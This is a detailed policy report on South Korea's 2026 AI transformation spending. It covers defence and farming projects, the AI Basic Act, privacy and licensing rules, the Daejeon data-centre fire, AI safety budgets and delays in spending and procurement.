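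Choi and Kim found that Korea had no such system for the government as a whole, and that the interior ministry managed OnAI mainly by how many people used it. Park Jeong-hyeon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, told them that some AX projects had produced real results but that proper evaluation was urgent. The easiest way to evaluate OnAI would be to compare agencies that already have it with those still waiting, before all 47 have it.

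## What are the defence and agriculture ministries doing with AI?

Defence and agriculture are both short of people, because the army is running out of recruits and farmers are getting old. Under the AI transformation (AX) plan, the defence ministry mainly pays companies to adapt civilian AI for military use. The agriculture ministry is putting its largest known sum into a new company in which private firms will hold a majority stake. Neither ministry appears to have published a total AI budget for 2026.

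### Defence

In the defence chapter of its AI Action Plan, the National AI Strategy Committee expects South Korea's standing forces to shrink from 450,000 people to 350,000 by 2040. Junior officers are also becoming hard to find. Personnel costs already make up 36% of the 65.9 trillion won defence budget for 2026, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. The committee wants the military to use AI first in logistics and administration, where it can adopt commercial systems quickly and reduce the number of staff it needs.

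The defence ministry is responsible for 23 of the Action Plan's recommendations, and 21 of them are in this chapter. These are some of the main deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | A defence AI committee and a bill on defence AI |
| Mid-2026 | A new procedure for acquiring AI |
| Mid-2026 | "AX hubs" for testing AI and training staff |
| End of 2027 | A defence foundation model based on a homegrown one |
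| End of 2029 | AI systems for non-combat work |
| End of 2030 | AI systems for combat |

The acquisition procedure may be the most important of these. The military has no separate way to acquire software, so AI has to go through the same fixed sequence of requirements, development and tests as a weapon. The committee wants short, repeatable cycles that would let the military, by 2030, update the AI in weapons at least every six months and the AI in support systems at least every three months. But an update can change how a system behaves, so the military would also have to test much faster than it does now.

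The foundation model has a tight schedule too. If the ministry waits until after the next evaluation in the government's model contest, in early 2027, to pick a homegrown model, it will have less than a year to adapt that model.

The ministry's 2026 budget proposal did not fully break down its AI spending, but funding for projects explicitly labelled as AI was due to rise by more than 20%, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025).

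#### Administration, logistics and surveillance

The defence ministry's part of AX Sprint consists of 20 projects, which will receive 40 billion won (0.06% of one year's defence budget) by the end of 2027. The money goes to companies and their partners, which can test their products in military units. If the tests go well, the ministry wants to introduce the products across the armed forces.

Kim Kwan-yong (2026), in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*, reported on 4 August that the ministry had chosen developers and work had begun. Several projects would help with routine tasks, such as forecasting the weather for operations, predicting how long equipment will last and supporting military doctors. Others are for surveillance and intelligence. One turns drone footage into 3D maps in real time, another monitors video, and a third analyses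 information from public sources.

The best-known project is a phone for soldiers, being developed by a group led by Samsung SDS. It is meant to replace the separate control equipment that drones from different manufacturers now need, and to translate during joint operations with American troops. Samsung has supplied the US Army with a military phone since 2018. The new phone is hard to classify as either support equipment or part of a weapon, because a system that controls reconnaissance drones could probably control armed ones too.

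Hannam University, a private university in Daejeon, will receive 26.8 billion won through 2030 to build and oversee shared AI infrastructure for five AI transformation (AX) hubs, according to *Hannam University Wins 26.8 Billion Won Defense AX Hub Project*.

#### Weapons

The larger sums probably go to weapons. The 2026 defence budget includes major investments in teams of soldiers and uncrewed vehicles, according to Chen Chuanren's *South Korea Boosts 2026 Defense Budget, Ramps Up Munitions Procurement*. Most of that money would go to arms manufacturers.

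For 2027, the government proposed only 3% of the requested budget for an uncrewed ground vehicle from Korea's Hanwha Aerospace, although the military had already selected the model. It proposed nearly all the money requested for foreign loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking a target, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). This fits poorly with the committee's hope in the Action Plan that AI will help make Korea one of the world's four largest arms exporters by 2030.

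#### Human control

The Ministry of National Defense describes AI mainly as an adviser. In *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), it promised "AI combat staff" to assist commanders and "AI policy staff" to support the minister. It also promised a steady supply of weapons with AI, but did not say whether a person would have to approve each attack.

The Action Plan's defence chapter also has no rule on who decides to fire. To guard against faulty software, it calls for tests and certification of the defence foundation model, and for a way to return quickly to an earlier version if something goes wrong. In a passage on training officers, the committee describes combat units that operate with minimal human intervention as an emerging reality.

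Keeping AI in an advisory role may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. A commander with a few seconds to respond to incoming drones has little chance to check the AI's proposal and may just accept it. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how much time and information the commander gets, as well as who gives the order.

### Agriculture

Agriculture minister Song Mi-ryung wants AI to help farmers deal with climate change and a rapidly ageing population, according to AgFunderNews' *South Korea says 'AI is no longer a choice'*. But most farmers cannot afford much new technology. The Korea Rural Economic Institute (2026) found that the average farm household earned 54.67 million won in 2025, but only 21.4% of that, about 11.7 million won (roughly $8,000), came from farming.

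Earlier support for "smart farms" mainly benefited larger or technologically advanced businesses, according to AgTechNavigator's *AI for all* (2026). In March 2026 the agriculture ministry presented an AI transformation (AX) strategy meant to include every farmer, whatever the size of the farm. The ministry plans centres where farmers can share machinery, and AI tools for grading livestock. It also wants to use AI to forecast the supply of farm products and improve services in rural areas, Park Hyo-joo wrote in the Electronic Times. In July, Kim Ki-rang reported for Newspim that the ministry had announced an AI app that compares grocery prices for shoppers.

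#### The farming platform

The agriculture ministry's main project is the "National Agricultural AX Platform", a company that will build AI greenhouses and sell AI services and robots to farms. The ministry planned a total investment of 290 billion won over five years, with up to 140 billion from the government, including 70 billion in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Private Sector-Led "Agri-Livestock AI" Model to Be Built*.

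The public sector will own 49% of the company and private investors 51%. The ministry prefers joint ownership to ordinary subsidies because it gives companies more freedom and makes long-term projects easier. It also wants the public sector to hold more than a third of the voting shares, which should be enough to block the most important decisions.

In July the ministry chose a group led by Daedong, a maker of farm machinery. The other members include the IT company LG CNS, a farming corporation, the city of Jeonnam-Gwangju and Muan County in the southwest. Their plan costs 254.6 billion won, of which Daedong expects to invest about 20 billion, Choi Ran reported for iNews24. Daedong will build a greenhouse of about 21 hectares in Muan and use data from the greenhouse to improve its AI.

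The partners hope for 1.53 trillion won in sales over 20 years, or about 77 billion won a year. Some of this would come from selling the greenhouse's own produce. The company could therefore compete with the farmers it is supposed to help, especially if serving small farms is less profitable than selling vegetables.

The partners had not yet founded the company when the ministry confirmed the group on 27 July, but planned to do so by the end of the year, according to Oh Jong-won of Newspim. Most farmers will probably not see its services before 2027.

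#### Farm, livestock and fisheries products in AX Sprint

The government does not appear to have published how much of AX Sprint's money goes to farming, livestock and fisheries, but the number of products gives a rough idea. The land, small-business and defence ministries account for 83 of the 229 products selected in June, and the industry ministry planned another 50, according to Kim Don-jeong. That leaves about 96 for six other ministries, including those for agriculture and fisheries. If the 96 were split evenly, the agriculture and fisheries ministries would have about 32 between them.

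The harvesting robots for cucumbers and strawberries are the clearest examples. The published summaries contain much less about livestock and fisheries. The AI livestock grading in the March strategy may be a separate project.

A strawberry grower might one day use such a robot with the platform's services. Sensors in the greenhouse would measure temperature, humidity and light, and cameras would photograph the plants. The software would compare these data with records from other greenhouses and might predict a harvest of 900 kilograms next week instead of the usual 1,000. It could then suggest warming the greenhouse slightly at night.

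The grower would decide whether the larger harvest was worth the heating bill. The forecast would also help the grower tell a supermarket how much fruit to expect. The robot would find ripe berries with a camera and pick them, while a worker collected those hidden under leaves. The robot would save the most labour, but the forecast would probably be cheaper and easier to offer to small farms.

#### Other farm AI

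Farmers already use simpler digital tools. Daedong's app checks the condition of farm machines and keeps a farm diary. It has 60,000 registered users, twice as many as 14 months earlier (Lee Seok-hoon, 2026, *대동, '대동커넥트' 누적 가입자 6만 명…1년 2개월 만에 2배 성장*). There is no sign that the state paid for the app, but it could give the new platform company a way to reach farmers. In June, Daedong's AI subsidiary agreed with the Rural Development Administration, the state's agricultural research agency, to connect their AI agents for farming, according to Edaily.

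A separate AI for agricultural and life sciences will open to the public in January 2027. Its developers trained it on about 33,000 papers and 3,000 research reports, and it cites sources for its answers, according to Kim Ki-rang's *논문 3만3000편 학습한 '농생명 AI'…내년 1월 공개* (2026).

### Which projects belong to the 2.4 trillion won?

Only the AX Sprint projects are clearly part of the 2.4 trillion won plan, because that sum includes the programme's 2026 budget, DigitalToday reported. The programme's 2027 funding is additional.

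| Project | Public money | Who receives it | Part of the 2.4 trillion won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence products in AX Sprint | 40 billion won by 2027 | Companies and their partners | Yes, the 2026 share |
| Farm and fisheries products in AX Sprint | Not published | Companies and their partners | Yes, the 2026 share |
| Farming platform | Up to 140 billion won, 70 billion of it planned for 2026 | The new joint company | Unclear |
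| Infrastructure for the defence AX hubs | 26.8 billion won through 2030 | Hannam University | Unclear |
| Weapons with AI | No full figure published | Mostly arms manufacturers | Unclear |

The farming platform is the unclear case most likely to be included in the 2.4 trillion won, because the agriculture ministry calls it an AX project and planned to spend money on it in 2026. Its 70 billion won would be about 3% of the total. Weapons are less likely to be included, since they have their own large budget and many of them together would take up much of the total.

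### Data, buyers and mistakes

The military has plenty of data, but most of it is secret, and even companies that make weapons have trouble getting access. The committee wants the defence ministry to sort the data by security level and, by the end of 2027, open a protected cloud where Korean companies can work with it. Farm data is less sensitive, but it is scattered across many farms, and farmers have received nothing for providing it.

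The government now plans to buy farm data, starting with a trial in 2028 after it works out what the data are worth, according to Park Hyo-joo (2026), in *농업데이터 수집서 구매로…2028년 시범사업 추진*. From 2027 it will also redesign Smart Farm Korea, its farm data platform, so that outside AI models can use the data directly, Park reported. These improvements will mostly come too late for the current AX Sprint projects, which last at most two years.

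A company that sells to the military has one main customer. If the tests succeed, a single decision can bring a very large order, but slow procurement can leave it unable to sell anything for years. A maker of harvesting robots has to convince many farmers one by one, and most of them earn little from farming. The shared machinery centres could help by buying robots that no single farm in the area can afford.

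The harm a mistake causes depends on the task as much as on the ministry. A bad harvest forecast may lose a grower a few sales, but a wrong temperature setting on a cold night could destroy the crop. In the military, a wrong maintenance forecast may only delay a repair, but a surveillance system that misidentifies a civilian as a soldier could get someone killed.

Mistakes can also spread when many people rely on the same model. If thousands of farmers plant more onions on its advice, the price will fall and they will all lose money. An enemy will also try to cause mistakes in the military's AI, for example by tampering with the data a model learns from. The committee therefore wants the defence ministry to hold regular exercises, starting at the end of 2026, in which experts attack its AI systems to find weaknesses.

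## Which rules on data, security and safety shape the projects?

A Korean agency that starts an AI project has to deal with copyright, the AI Basic Act, privacy law and the intelligence service's security rules. The one-stop plan offers legal advice on the AI Basic Act and privacy law. Several of these rules were still changing in 2026, when many of the projects had begun.

### The open licence for public works

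Korean government bodies publish reports, photographs, videos and other works under the Korea Open Government License, known in Korean as Public Nuri. A mark on each work shows how others may use it. All four existing types require users to name the source. Type 1 has no other condition, Type 2 forbids commercial use, Type 3 forbids changes and Type 4 forbids both.

These conditions had made it difficult to use public works for large-scale AI training, The Asia Business Daily reported. Developers can't easily name the source of everything a model has learned, and lawyers could argue about whether training changes a work.

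In January 2026 the government announced two new categories of works. Anyone could use a "Type 0" work for any purpose, including AI training, without conditions. The "AI type" would allow free use for AI training and keep the existing conditions for other uses. A museum could then let developers train AI on its photographs but still forbid the sale of prints.

The government had already tried this on a smaller scale in September 2025, when it gave the developers in its foundation model contest a temporary exemption to train on Type 1 and Type 3 works, the two types that allow commercial use. The exemption covered about 11 million of the 33.4 million items under the licence, according to DigitalToday. The new categories would be open to everyone, apparently including foreign developers.

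The January reports present the new categories as a plan and give no starting date, so it is unclear whether they have taken effect. Agencies would have to relabel their works, and they cannot give away rights they don't own, such as a freelance photographer's. The government promised an advice service at the Korea Culture Information Service Agency for people unsure whether they may train AI on a work.

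On 13 October the cabinet approved new rules to open more of the training data that companies and institutes produce with government money, Kim Mi-jeong reported for the technology news site ZDNet Korea. The science ministry also wants people to have one place to look up where public and private data are.

Neither change helps much with data that companies own, such as a factory's production records. Ko Byoung-chul, the computer scientist who called for early GPU allocation rules, wants the government to write standard contracts and set up security systems so that smaller companies can share this data without losing their trade secrets, according to Kim Dong-won.

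### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, six days before the government announced the 2.4 trillion won plan. Most of its duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI or use it to offer a product or service. State bodies can be operators too. An official who only uses an AI tool to summarise documents is a user, and the Act requires very little of users.

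The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Act lists the fields where this is likely, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending. It also lists decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for a public service or must pay a charge.

Suppose a city offers an online service in which AI assesses applications for a housing benefit. This would probably count as high-impact AI, so the city would have to:

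- tell applicants beforehand that the service uses AI;
- have a plan for managing risks and protecting applicants;
- be able to explain a result and the main criteria behind it, as far as this is technically possible;
- have people supervise the system;
- keep records of these measures.

If the service also used generative AI to write its replies, the city would have to label them as AI output. A chatbot that only gives the opening hours of the benefits office would need the notice and the label but not the other measures.

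The Act requires operators of high-impact AI only to make an effort to assess in advance how it will affect basic rights. Agencies that buy such products are supposed to give priority to those with an assessment, which gives companies a commercial reason to do one.

The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $21,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act has therefore given the projects that began in 2026 instructions to follow, with little threat of punishment.

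The Act does not cover AI used only for defence or national security. This probably exempts many of the defence ministry's surveillance and intelligence projects, although a company that sold the same product to a shopping centre would have to comply.

### Privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Act applies as soon as the city in the example handles an applicant's data. The city needs a legal basis, usually the applicant's consent or a task the law assigns to it, and may collect only the data it needs. If a company runs the system, the city must supervise that company and have a contract that limits what it does with the data.

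Training a model on personal data is often harder to justify than running one on it. Residents gave the city their income records to get a benefit, so the city cannot simply reuse them to develop a model. It can use the records for statistics or scientific research without asking for consent again if it replaces names and other identifying details with codes, but it must then prevent anyone from identifying the residents.

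A public body must also carry out a privacy impact assessment for any collection of personal data that covers at least one million people, or 50,000 if the data include identity numbers or sensitive information such as health records. A city service could easily reach the lower threshold, and a national tax or welfare service would almost certainly reach both.

Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, or demand an explanation of it. These rights do not cover automatic decisions that agencies make under the General Act on Public Administration. That law instead allows an agency to fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

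In the housing example, software could perhaps calculate a payment from income and family size if a statute permitted it. An official would have to make any judgment about whether an applicant was in particular hardship. The official could still use an AI recommendation, so the safeguard depends on whether the office gives its staff enough time to disagree with it.

These laws leave some problems unresolved. Kim Dong-won reported in December that Ko still counted liability for AI errors, copyright, privacy and algorithmic transparency among the problems the government had to solve before companies could adopt AI easily.

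### The fire at the Daejeon data centre

An agency's AI service also depends on the building that houses its data. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at the government's data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries from a computer room to the basement. A spark from one battery started a fire that destroyed the room. The government shut down the whole centre overnight, and all 709 of its systems stopped.

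The workers were moving the batteries to make the centre safer. The centre had a separate battery room in the basement when it opened in 2005, but its operator, the National Information Resources Service, put batteries next to the servers after it introduced cloud computing in 2012. A fire at a private data centre in 2022 drew attention to the danger, and in 2024 the operator began planning to separate the batteries from the servers.

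Firefighters had put out the fire by 6 p.m. the next day, but dust and damage to the power supply slowed the repairs. The government restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November. It moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu and finished on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won from the state's reserves for the recovery, including 130.3 billion to buy and rent computer equipment.

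Two days after the fire, President Lee told the National AI Strategy Committee to redesign the system. In its report of 25 February 2026, the committee found that no government data centre had a second site running the same system at the same time, so no other site could take over immediately. In March 2024, one agency had asked for a backup for a system in the highest category, but the operator refused because it had not yet settled its policy.

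The problem extended beyond Daejeon. In June 2025, 69.5% of the public facilities that ran the most important systems had no separate battery room. The government had tightened the rules for private data centres after the 2022 fire, but its own centres still fell short of that standard.

#### The redesign

The committee wants to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and move its systems elsewhere. It divides all government systems into four grades according to how much harm an interruption would cause:

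| Grade | Examples | Time to restore | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | At most 1 hour | Two sites run the system at the same time |
| A2 | Epidemic control | 3–12 hours | A second site is ready to take over |
| A3 | Official documents, budget accounts | 1–5 days | Another site has a current copy of the data |
| A4 | Agency websites, internal messengers | No target | Backup copies in another place |

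The AI tools for officials are hard to place in these grades. OnAI combines documents, which belong in A3, with messaging, which belongs in A4. The committee does not name a grade for OnAI or the common AI platform. A low grade would be reasonable while officials can do their jobs without AI, but less so if they start to depend on it.

The plan for 2026 was to build backups for 134 systems at a cost of 306 billion won, 50% more than the AX budget proposal set aside for public services. Thirteen of the systems would have two active sites, at a total cost of 212 billion won, or about 16 billion each. The other 121 would get copies of their data at another site for less than 1 billion each. The committee does not present this money as AX spending, and much of it will presumably go to equipment makers and cloud companies.

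The full programme runs until 2030 and covers another 8,207 systems. About 90% of them are in the lowest grade and will get only backup copies. Agencies with a backup site must also hold a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. The committee's model for these drills is the state nuclear power company, which cuts electricity to its own headquarters without warning.

Some responsibility is also moving to a new unit under Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, which is to review how agencies build and run their systems. The science ministers' meeting settles difficult cases. The interior ministry had argued for examining budgets and security standards before changing the organisation. It also thought the recovery times suited private clouds better than the government's older systems.

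The committee relies heavily on private clouds. It expected to move about 50 systems from Daejeon to these clouds in the second half of 2026, without a long planning study. Three larger systems, for the state budget, the post office and disaster alerts, were to test the approach.

The task force behind these proposals included executives from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Kakao, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, all of which could win business from the change. Ha Jung-woo, then the president's AI secretary, co-led it and had come from Naver Cloud. The task force's advice may still be right, since the fire showed how badly the government had looked after its own centre, but the government should have independent experts compare the costs.

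### Government networks and commercial AI

Korean agencies have separated their internal networks from the internet since the late 2000s, under rules from the National Intelligence Service. Many officials have one computer for internal work and another for the internet. This makes it harder for a hacker who gets into the internet computer to reach the internal one, but it also prevents officials from using online AI services on their internal computers.

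The intelligence service is replacing this with the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), and published the first full guidelines in September 2025. Under the new rules, protection depends on how sensitive the information is. An agency sorts its information into three classes, identifies the threats and chooses security measures. The framework includes a model for using generative AI in office work.

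The February 2026 plan uses the same classes to decide where data should be stored. The committee did not set rules for AI models, so the last column of the table is only an inference from its storage rules.

| Class | Typical contents | Where the data should be | Likely choice of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Defence, diplomacy, criminal investigations | Government or public data centres | Models that the government runs itself |
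| Sensitive | Personal data, business secrets | Certified private clouds | Models inside a certified cloud |
| Open | Everything else | Certified private clouds | Many commercial models, with suitable controls |

For example, an official translating a published brochure could probably use a commercial online service. A draft letter about a named taxpayer is sensitive, so the model that processes it should run in a certified cloud. For a document about a criminal investigation, the agency would need a model in a government-controlled data centre.

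Models available only through their developer's online service therefore cannot be used for the most secret work. Open-weight models, including several on the common AI platform, have an advantage there.

Certification also favours Korean companies. By spring 2025, Microsoft, Google and Amazon held only the lowest of three levels in Korea's cloud security certification. Korean providers held the higher levels, so sensitive data was much more likely to go to them.

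Agencies will need time to use the new freedom. Officials must first decide whether each system's information is classified, sensitive or open, and some may choose the stricter class to avoid blame. The intelligence service was supposed to publish a guide for these decisions by November 2026, seven months after the first national AI projects received their GPUs.

Foreign governments can also restrict access to commercial models. Ha, who became standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee in August, warned that month that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time. Ha cited an American control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A ministry that builds a service on such a model would need a second model ready in case it lost access.

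### How much is the government spending on AI safety?

Under its 2027 budget proposal, the science ministry would spend 27.4 billion won (about $19 million), or 0.3% of its AI budget, on AI safety and trust. The money would cover testing, red teams that try to make AI systems fail, work against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social effects. Models, computing and data would get 6.149 trillion won, 224 times as much. Lee Joo-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained the figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin (2026) reported them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

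The ministry's spending on performance and infrastructure is growing faster than its spending on safety. It had no money labelled for safety and trust in 2023, and in 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The 2027 proposal raised safety spending by 36% and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116%. This implies about 20 billion won for safety in 2026 and a ratio of roughly 141 to 1.

The ratio is a crude measure, because GPUs are expensive and safety research mainly needs people. Without the 3.85 trillion won for the frontier model's GPUs, the ratio would fall to about 84 to 1. Some of the computing could also be used for safety tests. About 3.3 trillion won of the ministry's AI budget is in neither category and may include work relevant to safety. But even on a generous reading, safety gets a very small share, and South Korea will need people who can test the frontier model it wants to build.

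Park describes the 9.43 trillion won total as the ministry's budget, but it covers only AI. Parliament left the total unchanged, though it is unclear whether the amount for safety changed.

#### The minister's reply

Bae had set out a general position in a post on 16 September, three weeks before Lee raised the figures. The heads of several leading AI companies had just called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Bae answered that Korea could not risk slowing down, because a country trying to catch up was in a different position from one already ahead. Ahn Se-jun reported that Bae wanted to press the accelerator boldly in research and industry but also to have working brakes.

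Lee used the same image at a parliamentary audit on 6 October, asking whether the government was pressing only the accelerator. The science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency use AI to look for weaknesses in important infrastructure and software. Lee pointed out that the 2027 proposal contained no money to run the agency's new centre for managing these weaknesses.

Bae replied that the ministry had asked for the money but did not get it when the government set its spending priorities. According to Seo and Ahn, the minister would try to secure it if parliament took an interest. His reply answers the question about the centre but does not explain why safety as a whole gets 0.3%.

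The missing money also matters outside the government. Officials have identified about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, healthcare and energy, where an attack could do widespread damage. Lee wanted the state to check more of them continuously with advanced AI, because companies could not find every weakness themselves.

#### The measures promised for December

The science ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). These probably result from a national master plan for AI safety that the ministry had begun to prepare. It formed a working group of officials and outside experts for the plan, and the group started work in October, according to Edaily's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026).

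The ministry does not appear to have published the measures by 5 December. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, so if the plan calls for much more testing or research, the ministry will have to find the money within its existing budget or wait for another budget.

### The security-focused model

The government also wants to use AI to protect its own systems. In July 2026 Bae announced a model that would specialise in finding weaknesses in software. Developers would fine-tune an existing model on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Public bodies would use it first, before the end of the year, and the government would then consider offering it to companies, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*.

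Fine-tuning a specialised model is much cheaper than building the planned frontier model with 10,000 GPUs. In July, Korean developers were each receiving the equivalent of only 500 to 735 GPUs. But a specialised model still depends on the abilities of the model it starts from. If attackers have access to a much better model, they may find weaknesses that the Korean one misses.

The schedule has become less clear since July. Seo and Ahn reported that at the October audit Bae gave July 2027 as the original date for the security model and promised to bring it forward in stages. The earlier date may refer to a first version for public bodies, and July 2027 to the finished model. If both dates refer to the same model, the government had quietly postponed it by at least half a year.

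The government will also have to decide who may use the model, because a tool that finds a security flaw in a tax system can help criminals break in as well as help officials fix it. Starting with public bodies makes it easier to control access, but each agency will need staff who can check the results and repair the software.

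## Was the money spent, and what got in the way?

The government does not appear to have published how much of the 2.4 trillion won it had spent by early December 2026. The published figures cover individual programmes, and most are low. Some are low mainly because projects started late in the year, which delays payments but does not mean the projects have failed.

The usual measure of spending is the execution rate, the share of a budgeted sum that an agency has paid out by a given date. A signed contract does not count until the agency pays, so a project can be well under way with a rate of zero. The rate can also overstate how much money has reached companies. For example, when the small-business ministry transfers grant money to TIPA, its technology agency, the ministry can count the money as spent before any company has received it. Korean budget analysts therefore often calculate a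 separate rate for money that has reached the final recipient.

The government must send its 2026 accounts to the National Assembly by the end of May 2027. Even then, calculating the share of the plan's budget that was spent will require adding up figures for the AI transformation programmes of 33 agencies.

### The known figures

| Programme | Who receives the money | Budget | Share spent | Part of the 2.4 trillion won? |
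|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business ministry's main AX programmes | Companies | Not given | Under 30%, date not given | At least partly |
| Courts' AI for trials | A group of companies | 4.24 billion won | 0% by September | Not shown |
| Courts' AI for sentencing | A company not yet chosen | 6.58 billion won | 0% by September | Not shown |
| AI innovation fund | AI companies, through eight smaller funds | Over 400 billion won | 12.9% by the end of June | Not shown |

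The fund's 12.9% figure comes from the Seoul Shinmun's *4000억 AI혁신펀드 87% '낮잠'… 3곳은 투자 0원* (2026). Three of the eight smaller funds had not invested anything, and one was not fully set up. Investment funds normally take several years to invest their money because their managers have to find good companies and negotiate with them. The low rate is less worrying than it would be for a one-year grant, but the fund still being set up is delayed.

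### The small-business ministry

The claim that the small-business ministry had spent under 30% comes from *AI 지원금, 성과가 없어도 계속 투자해야 할까* (2026), which the news site ZDNet Korea published on 7 October, during parliament's annual audit of the government. The article carries the byline of AMEET, an AI reporter. It does not identify the programmes or the lawmaker who raised the matter, or give the date of the data. No article by a human journalist appears to confirm the figure.

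In most of the article, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude play experts debating what the low rate means. Their explanations include technical setbacks, weak demand and procurement problems. The ministry's calendar suggests a simpler explanation, at least for its part of AX Sprint.

TIPA opened applications on 19 March, received 158 and announced 37 projects on 24 June. Work began in July, by which time TIPA counted 36 projects with a budget of 87 billion won, 64.5 billion for 2026 and 22.5 billion for 2027. On 4 August TIPA and the Korea Federation of SMEs, which helps to manage the projects, held a launch event for the programme in Seoul. By then there were 48 projects, according to Edaily's *제조 中企 AI 전환 시동...48개 과제 본격화* (2026). The additional projects probably came from a later round of selection, and if so, they started later than the others.

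If the ministry spread its 2026 payments evenly from July to December, it would have paid out 17% by the end of July, 33% by the end of August and 50% by the end of September. A rate just under 30% would be ahead of that schedule at the end of July, slightly behind at the end of August and well behind at the end of September. Lawmakers often receive their data some weeks before the October audit, so it is impossible to tell whether the ministry was behind without knowing the date of the figure. The figure may also include older programmes, such as smart factories, which have their own schedules.

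The ministry does not appear to have answered the claim in public. On 2 December, parliament still gave it an overall budget of 18.29 trillion won for 2027, 214.5 billion won more than the government had requested, as Bang Eun-joo (2026) reported in *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과*. The extra money may have gone to programmes unrelated to AI.

### The courts

South Korea's courts are independent of the government, and there is no evidence that they are among the 33 bodies in the plan. Their AI projects are still a useful comparison because the available figures are unusually detailed. Kim Dong-ah, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained the figures from the court administration and the sentencing commission, and Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported them in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*.

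The two projects had a combined 2026 budget of 10.8 billion won and had spent none of it by September, for different reasons.

In July 2025, the court administration signed a four-year contract worth 14.5 billion won with a group of companies for the project to support trials. It spent only 577 million won that year, or 12.3% of the project's 4.71 billion won budget for 2025. It carried over 3.9 billion won and spent it in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to about 95% of the 2025 budget. Because that money came from the 2025 budget, the execution rate for the 2026 budget stayed at zero. The payments were late. The work may be late too, but the spending figures alone are not enough to prove that.

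The sentencing project received its first budget, 6.58 billion won, in 2026. The plan was to choose a contractor, but none had been chosen by October. This delay is more serious because no company could start building the system.

The courts have asked for another 6.8 billion won for the two projects in 2027. Kim supports using AI to shorten trials but called it a typical waste of money to request more while failing to spend the existing budget on time. That criticism is stronger for the sentencing project. Cutting the trial project's budget could leave the courts unable to pay for work they have already ordered.

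Kim also objected to the way the courts handle personal data. The trial project will prepare about 7.24 million case records, including judgments and written arguments, for AI to search and learn from. It will also use more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts. The court administration did not carry out a new privacy impact assessment, saying that a 2022 assessment of its electronic litigation system had found no problems. Kim's office replied that the courts' own rules require a new assessment of any part of a system that changes. Choi's article contains no explanation from the courts for the unspent money.

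### Hospitals that stopped using AI

A programme can also fail after spending its whole budget. Lee Sang-hyuk (2026) reported in *정부 지원 끊기자 의료 AI도 멈췄다* that several small and regional hospitals introduced medical AI with national or local government money and stopped using it when the support ended. The AI reduced doctors' and nurses' workloads and made care more efficient, but it did not bring in more revenue, so the hospitals could not afford to renew their contracts.

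These subsidies are not known to belong to the 2.4 trillion won plan, but some AX projects could have the same problem once their free GPUs are gone. People in the industry want the government to support continued use as well as the initial purchase. This could be worthwhile for hospitals if the AI saves staff enough time, but the government would have to budget for it every year.

### Up to four years to buy a system

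Another problem is that government agencies buying AI for their own work can take four years to get from the first plan to the main project, as Choi Ho (2026) reported in *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*. The article covers a parliamentary debate on 10 August 2026 in which speakers blamed procurement for the slow spread of AI in the public sector.

The annual budget cycle accounts for much of the wait. An invented example shows how an agency that wants AI to check permit applications could lose four years:

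1. In the summer of 2026 the agency decides that it wants the system. It has just missed the deadline for 2027 budget requests, which is at the end of May.
2. In May 2027 it requests money for a planning study. Parliament approves the money in December.
3. In 2028 the agency hires a consulting company, which finishes the study in the autumn. The May deadline has passed again.
4. In May 2029 the agency requests money for the system itself, and parliament approves it in December.
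5. In the spring of 2030 the agency invites companies to bid. It signs the main contract that summer, and the winner starts building.

An agency with better timing could save a year or more, but a very large project might also need a feasibility study. The National AI Strategy Committee estimates that AI technology advances every three to six months. At that rate, it would advance 8 to 16 times between the agency's decision and the contract, leaving much of the planning study out of date.

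Son Kyung-ja, who heads an association of public bodies that order software, said at the debate that projects repeatedly become outdated before they start (Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026, *공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*).

AX Sprint avoided most of these steps because it pays grants to companies and the government waived the program's feasibility study. The ministries selected most of the products ten months after the cabinet approved the budget proposal. The government can therefore spend AX money faster on companies' products than on agencies' own services.

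#### Why the rules suit AI badly

In an ordinary software contract, the agency lists the functions it needs and checks that the finished program has them. An AI system can have every listed function and still be useless because too many of its answers are wrong. Kim Woo-je, a professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology who gave the main presentation at the debate, warned that the cost of improving accuracy can rise steeply. A contractor might raise a chatbot's accuracy from 70% to 80% by cleaning up a few documents, but then need months of work to reach 90%, which makes it hard to set a fair price in advance.

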